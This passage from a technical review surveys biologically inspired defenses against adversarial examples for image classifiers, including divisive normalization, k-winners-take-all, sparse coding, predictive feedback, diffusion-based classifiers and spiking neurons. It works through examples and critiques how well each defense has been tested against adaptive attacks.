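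R-Blur's accuracy depends heavily on where it fixates. When Shah and Raj counted an ImageNet picture as correct if the network classified it correctly from any of 49 positions, clean accuracy rose by about ten points, to the level of an ordinary ResNet. For some pictures, only a few positions worked. An attacker who could steer the gaze away from those positions might cause an error without making the object look like anything else. To test this, an evaluator would let the fixations update as the image changes, replace any yes-or-no choice with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, and attack the gaze and the classifier together.

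## Do lateral inhibition, divisive normalization and sparse coding help?

A unit in a standard network adds up its weighted inputs and sets a negative total to zero, regardless of what the other units in its layer are doing. But in the visual system, a neuron's response also depends on its neighbors. Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020) call this kind of rule a population nonlinearity in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, because each output is a function of the whole layer.

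Engineers have copied lateral inhibition in several ways. Divisive normalization divides each unit's response by the activity of nearby units. Sparse coding makes units compete until only a few stay active. A cruder rule, k-winners-take-all, switches off all but the k most active units. These mechanisms often help with noisy images, but most of the measured gains are small or disappear under attacks that take the mechanism into account.

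### Dividing by the neighbors' activity

*Image Segmentation via Divisive Normalization* (2024) gives the general formula, here with p and q for the two exponents:

yₖ = zₖ / ( βₖ + Σₛ γₖₛ |zₛ|ᵖ )^q

zₖ is the unit's response before normalization. The sum runs over a pool that includes the unit and its neighbors, γ sets how much each one counts, and β keeps the denominator away from zero.

Suppose β, γ and both exponents are 1, the unit's own response is 10, and its neighbors' responses add up to 29. The output is 10/40, or 0.25. The table shows what happens when an attacker changes these responses by 10%.

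| Change | Effect without normalization | Effect with normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Unit and neighbors all rise | +10% | +0.2% |
| Only the unit rises | +10% | +7.3% |
| Unit rises, neighbors fall | +10% | +15.5% |

Percentages are the fair measure because the division shrinks the signal along with the perturbation, and the next layer can reverse that shrinkage with larger weights. Normalization almost cancels a change that makes the whole patch stronger, such as higher contrast. An attacker who can push different pixels in different directions would choose the kind of change in the last row, which normalization amplifies.

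Another weakness is that normalization can amplify faint patterns. With β = 0.1, a unit at 0.05 whose neighbors also total 0.05 has the same output as before, 0.25. Adding 0.02 to the unit's response raises its output by about 0.07, to 0.32, so the output changes more than three times as much as the response. A barely visible pattern in a blank sky can therefore produce as strong an output as a real edge.

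### Noise and attacks give different answers

Push-pull inhibition has evidence only for noise. Some V1 neurons combine excitation from one pattern with inhibition from its negative, and *A Push-Pull Layer Improves Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks* builds this into a network's first layer:

response = max(0, push) − α · max(0, pull)

The pull filter is an enlarged, inverted copy of the push filter, so the layer has no extra weights to learn. On CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise of variance 0.005, which typically shifts each value by about 18 brightness steps, the layer raised a large network's accuracy from 48.6% to 63.2% and barely changed its accuracy on clean images. The experiments included no adversarial attacks, and the gain may not carry over to them. Random noise triggers the pull filter by chance, but an attacker can look for a pattern that excites the push filter without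 triggering the pull filter. *Implementing Divisive Normalization in CNNs Improves Robustness to Common Image Corruptions* adds normalization to a VOneNet and is also about corruptions.

*Neuro-Inspired Deep Neural Networks with Sparse, Strong Activations* (Cekic, Bakiskan and Madhow, 2022) tested a VGG-16 network against both noise and attacks after changing its first six blocks in three ways. Divisive normalization replaced batch normalization, a standard step that rescales each unit using averages recorded during training. A threshold kept only the strongest fifth of each filter's responses. An extra training term rewarded the most active tenth of units at each location and penalized the rest.

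Their normalization deals with the blank-sky problem. It divides by

σ · M_max + (1 − σ) · M

where M is the average response at that location, M_max is the highest such average anywhere in the image, and σ is 0.1. If M_max is 1 and a blank area averages 0.01, dividing by the local average alone would multiply responses there by 100. The mixture multiplies them by about 9.

The team trained on clean CIFAR-10 images and removed one part at a time.

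| Network | Clean | Gaussian noise | L∞ attack, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VGG-16 | 92.5% | 26.6% | 10.4% |
| All three changes | 87.3% | 64.0% | 21.5% |
| Batch instead of divisive normalization | 90.4% | 46.7% | 12.3% |
| No extra training term | 89.7% | 50.4% | 8.8% |
| No threshold | 89.9% | 37.5% | 3.7% |

Every version beat the ordinary network on noisy images. Under attack, two of the partial versions did worse than the ordinary network.

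Divisive normalization seems to add about nine points under attack, but some of that gain may come from removing the batch normalization it replaced. In *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020) found that batch normalization makes networks easier to fool, because adversarial images shift the averages it relies on. When they recomputed the averages from the images being classified, the added vulnerability disappeared. Testing a version of Cekic's network with neither kind of normalization would separate the two explanations.

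The threshold contributes the most, nearly 18 points. It is also the part most likely to give attacks misleading gradients, because it sets responses just below the cutoff to zero and passes those just above it in full. Cekic and colleagues found that gradient-free attacks did no better than gradient-based ones, which is some evidence that the gain is real, but they don't report an attack that smooths out the cutoff.

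In *Integrating Non-Classical Receptive Fields of the Primary Visual Cortex into CNNs*, Mohammed, Bagheri and colleagues (2025) apply divisive suppression from the surroundings after Gabor filters and noise. They report that their model beat the original VOneNet under PGD on CIFAR-10 and on 100 ImageNet classes. The short conference paper gives no accuracies or attack budgets and doesn't mention averaging gradients over the noise, so the size of the gain is unknown.

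### k-winners-take-all

*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) used a hard cutoff as its only defense. It replaced the usual rectifier in every layer with k-winners-take-all, which keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. In the most robust version, k was a tenth of the layer's units.

Suppose a winner-take-all layer has two units at 3.00 and 2.99, and a unit in the next layer weights them by 1 and −5. The first unit wins, so the next unit receives 3.00. If an attacker raises the second unit by 0.02, it wins instead, and the next unit receives −15.05. With ordinary rectifiers, the same change would lower that input by 0.1. The gradient at the starting point doesn't reflect the jump, because the losing unit contributes nothing to the next unit's input.

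Xiao and colleagues proved that such jumps are everywhere. Consider a layer of l units with m inputs and random initial weights, in which a share γ of the units win. Once l exceeds a constant times

(m/γβ) · log(m/γβ)

a change to the input is almost certain to alter the set of winners if its squared size, relative to the input's, is at least β. Only the part of the change that points away from the input's own direction counts, since scaling all the responses together leaves their ranking alone. Wider layers therefore switch winners after smaller changes. Training still works because the jumps are much rarer when the weights change and the image stays fixed.

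The designers deliberately broke the rule's gradient. They knew that BPDA could use smooth substitutes to get around this, but argued that the substitutes' errors would build up from layer to layer and make the attack fail. In their own tests on CIFAR-10, the rule seemed to add about 13 percentage points of robust accuracy to an ordinary network and about 7 to an adversarially trained one.

Tramèr and colleagues first ran a longer PGD attack of 400 steps. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. They then plotted the difference between the correct class's score and the highest score of any other class as they moved an image in one random direction. Even within a change of 0.1%, the plot consisted of flat stretches separated by jumps.

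Averaging the gradient over randomly shifted copies of the image gets past the jumps:

g(x) = average over δ of ∇ₓ L( f(x + δ), y )

They drew δ from Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255, so the average reflected the general slope across many stretches. The attack required two million gradients per image, but it removed almost all of the network's accuracy, with or without adversarial training. It also avoids the error buildup that Xiao's group had relied on, because it smooths the whole network at once instead of using a substitute for each layer.

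Tramèr's group also suspected that an attacker could succeed just by querying the network, though *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) notes that the group didn't test this.

A softer form of competition divides each layer into small blocks and chooses one winning unit per block at random. *Local Competition and Stochasticity for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021) reports large gains in robustness to PGD attacks with this method, but much smaller gains when the strongest unit always wins. Most of the improvement therefore came from the random choice, so attacks used to test the design need to average gradients over repeated random draws, as with any other noisy network.

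### How sparse coding settles on a few features

Sparse coding picks its winners according to how well they explain the image together. It treats an image s as a weighted sum of stored features, the columns of a matrix Φ, and looks for the weights a that minimize

E = ½ ‖s − Φa‖² + λ Σ |aᵢ|

The first term penalizes errors in rebuilding the image, and the second penalizes activity. With a larger λ, fewer features stay active.

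The locally competitive algorithm (LCA) finds these weights with a layer of units that inhibit one another. Each unit has an internal state uₖ, similar to a neuron's voltage, which changes over time:

τ · duₖ/dt = bₖ − Σ Gₖₙ aₙ − uₖ

aₖ = max(0, uₖ − λ)

Here bₖ measures how well feature k matches the image, Gₖₙ is the overlap between features k and n, and the sum covers all the other units. The time constant τ sets how fast the units' internal states change. A good match raises a unit's internal state, and active units with similar features lower it. When a unit crosses the threshold, its output rises from zero, so it doesn't jump as it does in k-winners-take-all.

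Suppose two features of length 1 have an overlap of 0.8, the threshold λ is 0.1, and the image is exactly the first feature. The image's matches with the two features are 1 and 0.8. Ordinary units with the same threshold would respond with 0.9 and 0.7. In the LCA, the first unit settles at 0.9 and inhibits the second by 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The second unit's state is then 0.08, which is below the threshold, so its output is 0.

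### Curved response surfaces

An ordinary unit's response doesn't change when the added pattern is at right angles to its feature, so all the images that give it the same response lie on a flat surface. In an LCA layer, the added pattern can activate a competing unit. In the example, adding a pattern of length 0.1 that is at right angles to the first feature and points toward the second switches the second unit on at 0.11. The first unit drops from 0.90 to 0.81, although the image contains as much of the first feature as before. The image would need more of that feature to keep the first unit at 0.90, so the unit's equal-response surface curves away from the origin.

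A gradient attack moves at right angles to these surfaces. If the surface is flat, the attack moves parallel to the unit's feature from any starting point, but if it is curved, the attack first moves toward the feature and then along it. Paiton and colleagues conclude that an attacker who wants to excite an LCA unit has to make the image look more like what the unit detects. When they altered a handwritten 1 until the network classified it as a 3 with high confidence, the result resembled a 3.

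They note that the geometry predicts the direction of an attack but doesn't directly predict its size, so they measured the size. They trained small classifiers with and without an LCA first layer on MNIST and grayscale CIFAR-10, with the same number of trainable weights and similar accuracy. The attack changed each of 10,000 test images, with no limit on the size of the change, until the network was 90% confident in a randomly chosen wrong class. In all but one comparison of the two-layer networks, those with an LCA layer required larger changes. The benefit was weaker on CIFAR-10 and with deeper classifiers, which suggests that one LCA layer may help less in a large network. Because the attack had no size limit, the experiment gives no robust accuracy to compare with other defenses.

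The two-feature example also shows a weakness of sparse coding. Lengthening the added pattern from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the first unit's activity by another 0.13 and raises the second's by 0.17. In the ordinary layer, the first wouldn't change and the second would rise by 0.06. When two similar features are active together, a slight change in the image can shift a lot of activity from one to the other. *Sensitivity of Sparse Codes to Image Distortions* attributes the instability of sparse codes to such cancellation between active features. It also reports that a nearest-neighbor classifier did worse with sparse codes than with the original images.

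### Locally competitive networks under attack

Early support for sparse coding came from tests with attacks that didn't target it. In *Classifiers Based on Deep Sparse Coding Architectures*, for example, Springer, Strauss and colleagues (2018) used adversarial images transferred from other networks.

*LCANets* (2022) put an LCA layer at the front of standard CNNs and describes the first attacks with full knowledge of a sparse-coding layer in a CNN. (Paiton's networks were fully connected.) The results depended on the test:

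- *Corruptions.* On damaged CIFAR-10 images, the networks were significantly more accurate than standard CNNs.
- *Black-box attack.* On UCF-101, a set of video clips of human actions, they were competitive with a VOneNet and an adversarially trained network.
- *White-box PGD.* On the same clips, they were not robust. The paper concludes that "sparse coding layers are not very robust to white-box attacks", contrary to earlier hypotheses.

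This is strong evidence because it comes from the layer's own designers, who had reason to hope for a better result. They did find that an LCA front end made adversarially trained networks more robust to both corruptions and attacks, on CIFAR-10 according to Teti, who presented the work. That combination is worth an independent test, because adding k-winners-take-all to adversarial training also looked useful until the benefit did not hold up against an adaptive attack. *LCANets++* (2023), a later version for audio, uses LCA layers at several depths and reports fewer errors on perturbed and attacked recordings.

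### Attacking a layer that has to settle

An LCA layer computes its output through many small updates, and an attacker has three ways to get a gradient through them. The most direct is *unrolling*, which treats each update as another layer and runs backpropagation through all of them. It gives the exact gradient for the number of updates the defender uses, but it needs memory for every update, and the gradient can shrink over many updates.

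The *implicit gradient* skips the updates and differentiates the settled state. If Φ_A contains only the features of the active units, their outputs satisfy

a = (Φ_AᵀΦ_A)⁻¹ (Φ_Aᵀ s − λ)

with λ subtracted from every entry. The derivative with respect to the image is then (Φ_AᵀΦ_A)⁻¹Φ_Aᵀ. In the example with both units active, it gives −1.33 and 1.67 per unit length of the added pattern, which matches the changes of −0.13 and 0.17 above.

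Both methods can miss silent units, because a silent unit has a gradient of zero even if a tiny change would activate it. In the example, a pattern of length 0.033 is enough to switch the second unit on. Ordinary rectifiers have this problem too, but a sparse layer has far more silent units. The attacker can fix this with a *smooth substitute*, such as a threshold with a rounded corner, which gives silent units a small gradient. If the layer only cleans up the image and passes it on, the attacker can also treat its output as equal to its input when computing gradients, as in BPDA.

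The attack on k-winners-take-all used smoothing, averaging over shifted images. Paiton's group and the LCANets team ran gradient attacks on networks that included the LCA layer. An evaluator should try more than one of the three methods and keep the lowest accuracy, because each can fail differently.

### Holding correlations fixed

*Fixed Inter-Neuron Covariability Induces Adversarial Robustness* (2023) introduces another layer whose activity has to settle, built by Shah and Raj, who also designed R-Blur. The way neurons vary together tends to stay the same for long periods, even when that limits an animal's learning. Shah and Raj suspected that this rigidity protects perception, since an attacker could only produce activity patterns that respect the usual correlations. They first found that, in ordinary networks, adversarial training made the correlations between units change less under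 attack.

Their layer takes 16 gradient steps to reduce

‖a − max(0, Wa + b)‖² + λ ‖x − Va − c‖²

where x is the layer's input and a its output. The first term makes each unit agree with a prediction from the other units. W has zeros on its diagonal so that no unit can predict itself. The second term requires the output to retain enough information to rebuild the input, which stops the layer from settling on all zeros. Training learns W, V, b and c, which then stay fixed.

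Shah and Raj compared small networks with and without this layer on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and recordings of spoken digits. They trained both on clean data.

| Data and L∞ budget | Ordinary network | With fixed covariability |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.05 | 90.0% | 88.1% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 52.6% | 54.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.05 | 39.2% | 46.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | 7.7% | 12.7% |
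| Spoken digits, 0.0001 | 20.7% | 32.2% |

The gains on clothing and speech are modest but fairly consistent. On MNIST, the text reports an average gain of 6 points, but the accuracies in the paper's table give an average gain of about 1.5. The paper also calls the attack AutoAttack in one place and Auto-PGD in another, so it's unclear whether the test included Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients and is therefore a useful check on a layer with an internal loop.

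Adversarial training removed much of the covariability layer's advantage. At the training budget of 0.3, the ordinary network scored higher than the network with the layer on both MNIST (74.9% to 70.4%) and Fashion-MNIST (42.4% to 35.1%). On speech, the network with the layer kept a lead of 2.4 points, averaged over several budgets.

### What mathematics can guarantee

Sparse coding does allow some guarantees that hold against every attack. Suppose all features have length 1, no two overlap by more than μ, and at most k are active at any point between the original image and the attacked one. As long as (k − 1)μ is below 1, the settled outputs obey

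‖change in a‖ ≤ ‖change in s‖ / √(1 − (k − 1)μ)

With two active features (k = 2) and an overlap of μ = 0.8, the limit is 2.24 times the change in the image, and the example reached 2.13 times. If a linear classifier applied to the code scores the correct class m higher than another class, and the two classes' weights differ by a vector w, no image change with an L2 norm below m√(1 − (k − 1)μ)/‖w‖ can reverse that lead. Similar theorems exist for networks with several sparse layers, and they give stronger guarantees for layers that run the full competition than for layers that apply a single threshold.

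These conditions are hard to meet with photographs. Even if the largest overlap between features is only 0.05, the guarantee disappears once 21 features are active. Image codes often have more features than pixels, so some features must overlap, and a detailed picture needs many active features. The attacker can also try to activate more, so a defender has to show that the number of active features stays within the limit for every permitted change as well as for the clean image.

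## Do predictive coding and generative feedback help?

Sparse coding represents an image with the features of a single layer. Predictive coding extends the idea to a whole network. Each layer predicts the activity of the layer below, and the network adjusts its activity over several steps to reduce the prediction errors. Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed this in 1999 as an account of feedback in the visual cortex.

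Predictive coding is appealing as a defense because an adversarial pattern resembles nothing the higher layers have learned to predict. Given an altered photograph of a cat, those layers predict fur and an ear, the pattern is left over as an error, and feedback pushes the lower layers back toward representing fur. *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback* (Huang, Gornet and colleagues, 2020) also cites evidence that altered images can fool people when feedback has no time to act.

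Adding feedback to ordinary networks has made them only slightly more robust in tests. Classifiers built entirely around a generative model have scored much higher, but their designers could rarely compute exact gradients through them.

### Adding feedback to a finished network

Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2021), in *Predify*, started with two CNNs already trained on ImageNet, VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0. They gave each block of layers a decoder that rebuilds the activity of the block below, trained the decoders on clean images, and left the original weights alone. The network first runs as usual. Then every block repeats the update

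eₙ(t+1) = β · Wₙeₙ₋₁(t+1) + λ · dₙ(t) + (1 − β − λ) · eₙ(t) − α · ∇εₙ₋₁(t)

where eₙ is the activity of block n. The four terms are:

- *Feedforward input.* Wₙeₙ₋₁ is what the block below sends up through the original weights. For the first block this is the image, which never changes.
- *Feedback.* dₙ is the activity that the block above predicts for this one.
- *Memory.* The block keeps part of its previous activity.
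- *Error correction.* εₙ₋₁ is the mean squared error of this block's own prediction of the block below. Following the gradient downhill makes that prediction more accurate.

The default settings are β = 0.8, λ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, which leaves 0.1 for memory.

Suppose an image has two pixels, which were always equal in the training images. The first layer copies them. The second takes their average and predicts that both pixels have this value. The clean image is (1, 1), and an attacker changes it to (1.2, 0.8). The average is still 1, so the feedback predicts (1, 1), and the first unit becomes

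0.8 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1.2 − 0 = 1.18

The error term is zero because the first layer still matches the image exactly. In the second step, the memory term is 0.1 × 1.18 and the error term moves the unit 0.0002 back toward the image, giving 1.178. A third step doesn't change the first three decimals.

Feedback has removed about 11% of the attacker's change and can't remove more, because the network keeps weighting the altered image eight times as heavily as the prediction. If the attacker had chosen (1.2, 1.2), feedback would have removed nothing, since the second layer would predict 1.2 for both pixels. Feedback only resists changes that make the image differ from what the higher layers predict, and an attacker who has the network's weights can search for changes that don't.

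The measured gains are also modest. Under heavy Gaussian noise, 15 steps raised EfficientNet's accuracy from 17.0% to 23.6% and VGG16's from 5.6% to 7.1%, but also lowered EfficientNet's accuracy on clean images by two points. Across 19 kinds of corruption, the default settings did not improve overall performance, but settings tuned on Gaussian noise did.

Choksi and colleagues attacked 1,000 images that each network classified correctly at every step. They used two variants of PGD, one under L∞ and one under L2, and on 100 images they also ran HopSkipJump, which uses only the network's answers. On average, the attacks succeeded slightly less often as the number of steps grew, with some reversals. The HopSkipJump result is useful because that attack doesn't need a gradient through the loop. But all the attacks were targeted at one particular wrong class, which makes them easier to resist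 than attacks that accept any error. Choksi and colleagues describe their networks as far from the best defenses.

### Feedback from the network's own guess

The network from Huang and colleagues, CNN-F, starts its feedback from the class scores. After a first pass, a mirrored network runs backward from the scores and generates the features g that such an image should have at an early layer. The network moves its actual features h toward them and runs forward again:

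h ← h + η(g − h)

Where the feedback predicts a negative value, it also makes a unit respond to negative inputs instead of positive ones. On CIFAR-10, the network ran for two rounds with a step size η of 0.1, so 0.9², or 81%, of the original features remained.

The team adversarially trained CNN-F and the same network without feedback, then compared them on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. One attack on CNN-F targeted the scores from the first pass and ignored the feedback, while the other targeted the final scores and differentiated through all the rounds. They ran each attack with PGD and with SPSA, which estimates gradients from the network's outputs.

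| Network | Clean | PGD, first pass | PGD, all rounds | SPSA, first pass | SPSA, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 79.1% | 42.3% | 42.3% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| With feedback | 78.7% | 48.9% | 49.4% | 68.8% | 51.5% |
| With feedback, scores averaged over rounds | 80.3% | 48.7% | 55.0% | 71.6% | 58.8% |

Feedback adds 6.6 points when judged by its worst result. Some of that gain may come from an extra training loss, which pulled the features CNN-F generated for attacked images toward the features of clean ones. On Fashion-MNIST, the gain was at most 2.5 points.

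There are also signs that the PGD attack was weak. In another version of CNN-F, which generated features at an earlier layer and averaged the scores, accuracy was 45.6% against an attack that ignored the feedback and 67.4% against one that used it. An attacker who uses more information shouldn't do 22 points worse. Huang's group say this happens because the switching units have no exact derivative, so the attack approximates it, and because unrolling the rounds makes the network several times deeper.

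The SPSA results also suggest that a better gradient might lower the 48.9% further. SPSA was far weaker than PGD on the ordinary network but almost as strong on the feedback network, and it fooled the feedback network more often than the ordinary one. PGD seems to have lost most of its usual advantage on the feedback network.

Huang and colleagues sensibly rely on the lowest score in each row, but even that is a little high. Athalye and colleagues recommend scoring each image by its worst attack, as AutoAttack does, which can lower the score but not raise it.

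### Why extra steps may help, or only seem to

Running more feedback steps can improve a network's answers. On attacked Fashion-MNIST images, CNN-F corrected some of its wrong initial classifications in later rounds. In the Predify networks, the activity for a noisy image moved toward the activity for the clean one, although the decoders had not been trained on noisy images. Even an attacker with perfect gradients would still have to overcome such corrections.

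But robustness can also appear to rise because the attack gets weaker. If each step passes back half of the gradient, only about a thousandth remains after ten steps. This shrinkage doesn't hurt PGD until the values round to zero or become smaller than the approximation errors. Both networks also give the gradient a shorter path back to the pixels, because Predify's first block receives the image again at every step and CNN-F keeps 90% of its early features from one round to the next.

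Attacks can also leave out some of the system's processing steps. A change computed to fool the first pass may no longer work after two rounds of feedback, even if a slightly different change of the same size would. The attacker should therefore target the system's final output, using the unrolled or implicit gradients described for sparse coding.

A poorly trained baseline can also make feedback look useful. Choksi's group reran the code for a predictive coding network published in 2018 by Haiguang Wen and colleagues. The network's accuracy had seemed to rise from 60% to over 70% with more steps, but those figures came from seven separate networks, each trained for a different number of steps. With a better learning-rate schedule, the version without feedback reached 70%, and with added normalization layers it matched the feedback network. All of these accuracies were measured on clean images,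 not under attack.

### Asking which class would best generate the image

Some designers drop the ordinary classifier altogether. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, trained a separate generative model for each of the ten digits. To classify an image x, their system searches each model for the settings z that best reproduce it:

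score(c) = max over z of [ −‖G_c(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − penalty(z) ]

G_c(z) is the image that the model for digit c generates from settings z, and the penalty discourages unusual settings. The search tries 8,000 random settings and improves the best one with 50 gradient steps. Apart from some rescaling, the classifier then picks the digit with the highest score. This method is called *analysis by synthesis*.

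The score depends on the distance between the image and the nearest one the system can generate for each digit, and an attacker who moves the image by an L2 distance r can change that distance by at most r. Ignoring the penalty, suppose the nearest "3" is 3 units away and the nearest "7" is 5 units away. The attacker has to move the image at least (5 − 3)/2 = 1 unit to make the two digits equally close. With the penalty included, the guaranteed distance on MNIST averaged 0.69, provided the search finds the closest image.

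Schott and colleagues also tested a version that first rounds every pixel to black or white. They ran many attacks and kept the most effective one for each image.

| Network | L2, 1.5 | L∞, 0.3 | Up to 12 changed pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CNN | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| CNN with rounded pixels | 3% | 64% | 38% |
| Adversarial training for L∞ | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| Analysis by synthesis | 80% | 8% | 78% |
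| Analysis by synthesis with rounded pixels | 39% | 77% | 82% |

Analysis by synthesis did very well under the L2 and pixel-count limits, where the adversarially trained network was weak. Its L∞ result depends heavily on rounding, which gives even an ordinary CNN 64% accuracy under that limit. But rounding halves the accuracy of analysis by synthesis under L2, so no version was strong under all three limits.

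The attackers could not differentiate through the model's search, which its designers acknowledge may have given it an unfair advantage. They instead used estimated gradients, attacks based only on the model's answers, and an attack built for this model that moves the image step by step toward the best match from a wrong class. Many of the resulting images looked to people like something between two digits, as one would expect if the model judges shape. However, the method didn't scale, and a first attempt on CIFAR-10 reached only 54% accuracy on clean images.

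### A generative classifier that barely used its images

Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses, including a generative classifier that Yingzhen Li and colleagues published in 2019. The classifier computes a score for each class by encoding the image as a random code, rebuilding both the image and the label from that code, and adding up four terms. In the original tests, even changes of 25/255 on CIFAR-10 hadn't reduced its accuracy to zero.

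Tramèr's team compared the four terms in the classifier's score and found that only the label term mattered, because the others, including how well the model rebuilt the image, hardly differed between classes. The classifier was in effect an ordinary label predictor with noise added by the generative parts. The team ran PGD on the label term alone, averaging over 100 random codes instead of the usual 10, and accuracy fell below 5% on both MNIST (at a perturbation size of 0.3) and CIFAR-10 (at 8/255).

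The CIFAR-10 version's second weakness was that it modeled the features of a pretrained VGG network instead of the pixels, so an attacker could alter an image until its VGG features matched those of another class. This fooled the classifier every time, along with a detector meant to reject suspicious inputs. Neither attack carries over directly to analysis by synthesis, which compares pixels and has no label predictor. Tramèr and colleagues didn't test that model and left that as an exercise for readers.

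### Diffusion models as classifiers

Later designers had much better generative models to work with. A diffusion model learns to predict the noise that someone has added to an image, and it can take a class label as a hint. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, add noise to the image at many strengths and measure how well the model predicts it under each label. The label with the smallest error wins:

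p(y | x) ∝ exp( −average of w · ‖predicted noise given y − true noise‖² )

where w weights the different noise strengths. There is no separate label predictor or feature extractor to attack, and AutoAttack can differentiate through the whole calculation. Gradients from different random draws were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 98.5%, so noise wasn't hiding them.

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, this classifier kept 35.9% accuracy. That is well above the 0% to 8% that three earlier generative classifiers kept, but only half of what strong adversarial training gives. Chen and colleagues argue that a perfect diffusion model would do far better, since an idealized version scored 100%. But they built that version from a set that included the test images and their labels. It works much like a lookup of the nearest stored picture, and an image changed by 8/255 is still closest to its own original.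 The 100% score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would classify new pictures.

They then added a cleanup stage that loosely resembles predictive coding. Before classifying an image, the system shifts it by up to 8/255, in five steps, toward images to which the diffusion model assigns higher probability. On 512 test images, robust accuracy rose to 75.7%, versus 70.9% for the best adversarially trained network in their comparison.

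This gain may be overstated if the attack on the cleanup stage was too weak. Memory limits let Chen's group compute exact gradients through only one cleanup step. For the full five steps, they used BPDA, treating the cleanup as if it returned the image unchanged when computing gradients. With one step, the two methods gave similar results (69.5% and 69.9%), which supports the approximation. But the last six points of the gain come from the four additional steps, and no one has tested those steps with an exact-gradient attack. An attack that also tried to make the altered image look probable did no better than BPDA.

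Chen and colleagues' results show why exact gradients matter. DiffPure, an earlier defense that cleans images with a diffusion model before passing them to an ordinary classifier, had a published accuracy of 71.3%. When they attacked it using exact gradients, ten draws per step and larger steps, its accuracy fell to 44.5%.

They also report 89.5% accuracy under an attack called StAdv, which warps the image instead of changing its brightness. The L∞ and L2 adversarially trained networks kept about 5% or less. This could be an advantage, since the diffusion model wasn't trained against any particular attack. However, the version without cleanup kept its clean accuracy of 93.6% under StAdv, so the attack needs checking before the defense gets credit.

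The basic method is also slow because it runs a large network for every class at every noise strength. Chen's group modified the network to handle all the classes at once, and *Efficient Image-to-Image Diffusion Classifier for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) redesigns the classifier to reduce the computation further.

### Predictive training in 2026

The network in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) uses prediction only in training. It first learns to predict one altered view of a picture from another, then learns the labels. It has no feedback that regenerates the image. Its units behave like small rotating arrows that start in random directions and pull on their neighbors for three steps in each of three blocks.

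On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the network kept 76.6% accuracy under AutoAttack's randomized version with 20 gradients averaged per step. The rotating units alone gave 65.0%, and predictive training added nearly 12 points. Predictive training did not help an ordinary ResNet50, which stayed below 1%. The effect is also fragile. When the arrows had four dimensions instead of two, clean accuracy rose from 86.8% to 92.1%, but robust accuracy fell to 0.03%.

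The 76.6% is too high, because adversarial images made for an ordinary ResNet50, with no knowledge of the defense, lowered accuracy to 70.6%. Habibi and colleagues report this result and accept that stronger adaptive attacks may lower accuracy further. They take Square Attack's weaker performance compared with AutoAttack as a sign that the network's gradients are useful, but the transferred images are evidence that attacks using those gradients miss many adversarial examples. Their claim to beat earlier randomized defenses also relies on DiffPure's old figure of 71.3%, not the 44.5% that Chen's group measured. An easy next test would be to start PGD from the transferred images, which already fool the network more often than AutoAttack does.

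## Are spiking neural networks harder to attack?

The units in a spiking neural network exchange only ones and zeros, like the spikes of real neurons, whereas those in a predictive coding network exchange ordinary numbers. Engineers value spiking networks mainly because they could run on very little energy, but several early studies also found them harder to fool. That advantage has shrunk as attackers have learned to compute better gradients. In the most direct comparison with ordinary networks of equal clean accuracy, the spiking networks were less robust.

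### A neuron that leaks and fires

The usual unit is the leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neuron. It adds up its input in a running total called the membrane potential, v, and loses part of that total at every time step:

v(t) = λ · v(t−1) + I(t)

I(t) is the weighted input at step t, and λ is the share of the potential v that the neuron keeps. When v reaches a threshold θ, the neuron emits a spike and v drops back to 0. When λ = 1, nothing leaks, and the unit is a plain integrate-and-fire neuron.

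Suppose λ is 0.9, θ is 1, and the neuron receives the same input at each of eight steps.

| Input per step | Potential at steps 1, 2 and 3 | Spike train | Spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.36, 0.68, 0.98 | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 | 2 |
| 0.40 | 0.40, 0.76, 1.08 | 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 | 2 |
| 0.52 | 0.52, 0.99, 1.41 | 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 | 2 |
| 0.53 | 0.53, 1.01, 0.53 | 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 | 4 |

Raising the input from 0.40 to 0.52 does not change the output, but raising it another 0.01 doubles the number of spikes.

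In *rate coding*, the message is the number of spikes divided by the number of steps, so the first three rows all mean 0.25. In *latency coding*, the message is the time of the first spike, so the first two rows mean different things. *Direct coding* inputs a picture by feeding the network the same pixel values at every step. *Poisson coding* instead draws a random 1 or 0 for each pixel at each step, with the chance of a 1 equal to the pixel's brightness.

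### Reasons to expect robustness

The table illustrates the first argument for spiking networks, that all-or-nothing spikes absorb small changes. The leak may help too, because a weak input drains away before it can build up. In the example, a steady input below 0.1 never triggers a spike, but without the leak, an input of 0.09 would trigger one on the twelfth step.

Poisson coding adds noise. Over eight steps, a pixel at 0.50 produces an average of 4 ones, with a standard deviation of 1.4. An attacker who brightens it by 8/255 raises the average by only 0.25. That change is much smaller than the noise in one pixel but, as with the VOneBlock's noise, it may still be detectable across many pixels.

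The last argument is that sparse gradients, in which many entries are zero, weaken attacks. The effect of a small L∞ attack depends on the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and zero entries add nothing to that sum.

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (Lin and Sengupta, 2025) summarizes the early evidence. Saima Sharmin and colleagues found spiking networks more robust than ordinary ones, and leaky neurons more robust than those without a leak. Ling Liang and colleagues found that attackers needed larger changes to fool a spiking network. Other groups reported advantages for Poisson coding and for coding by the time of the first spike.

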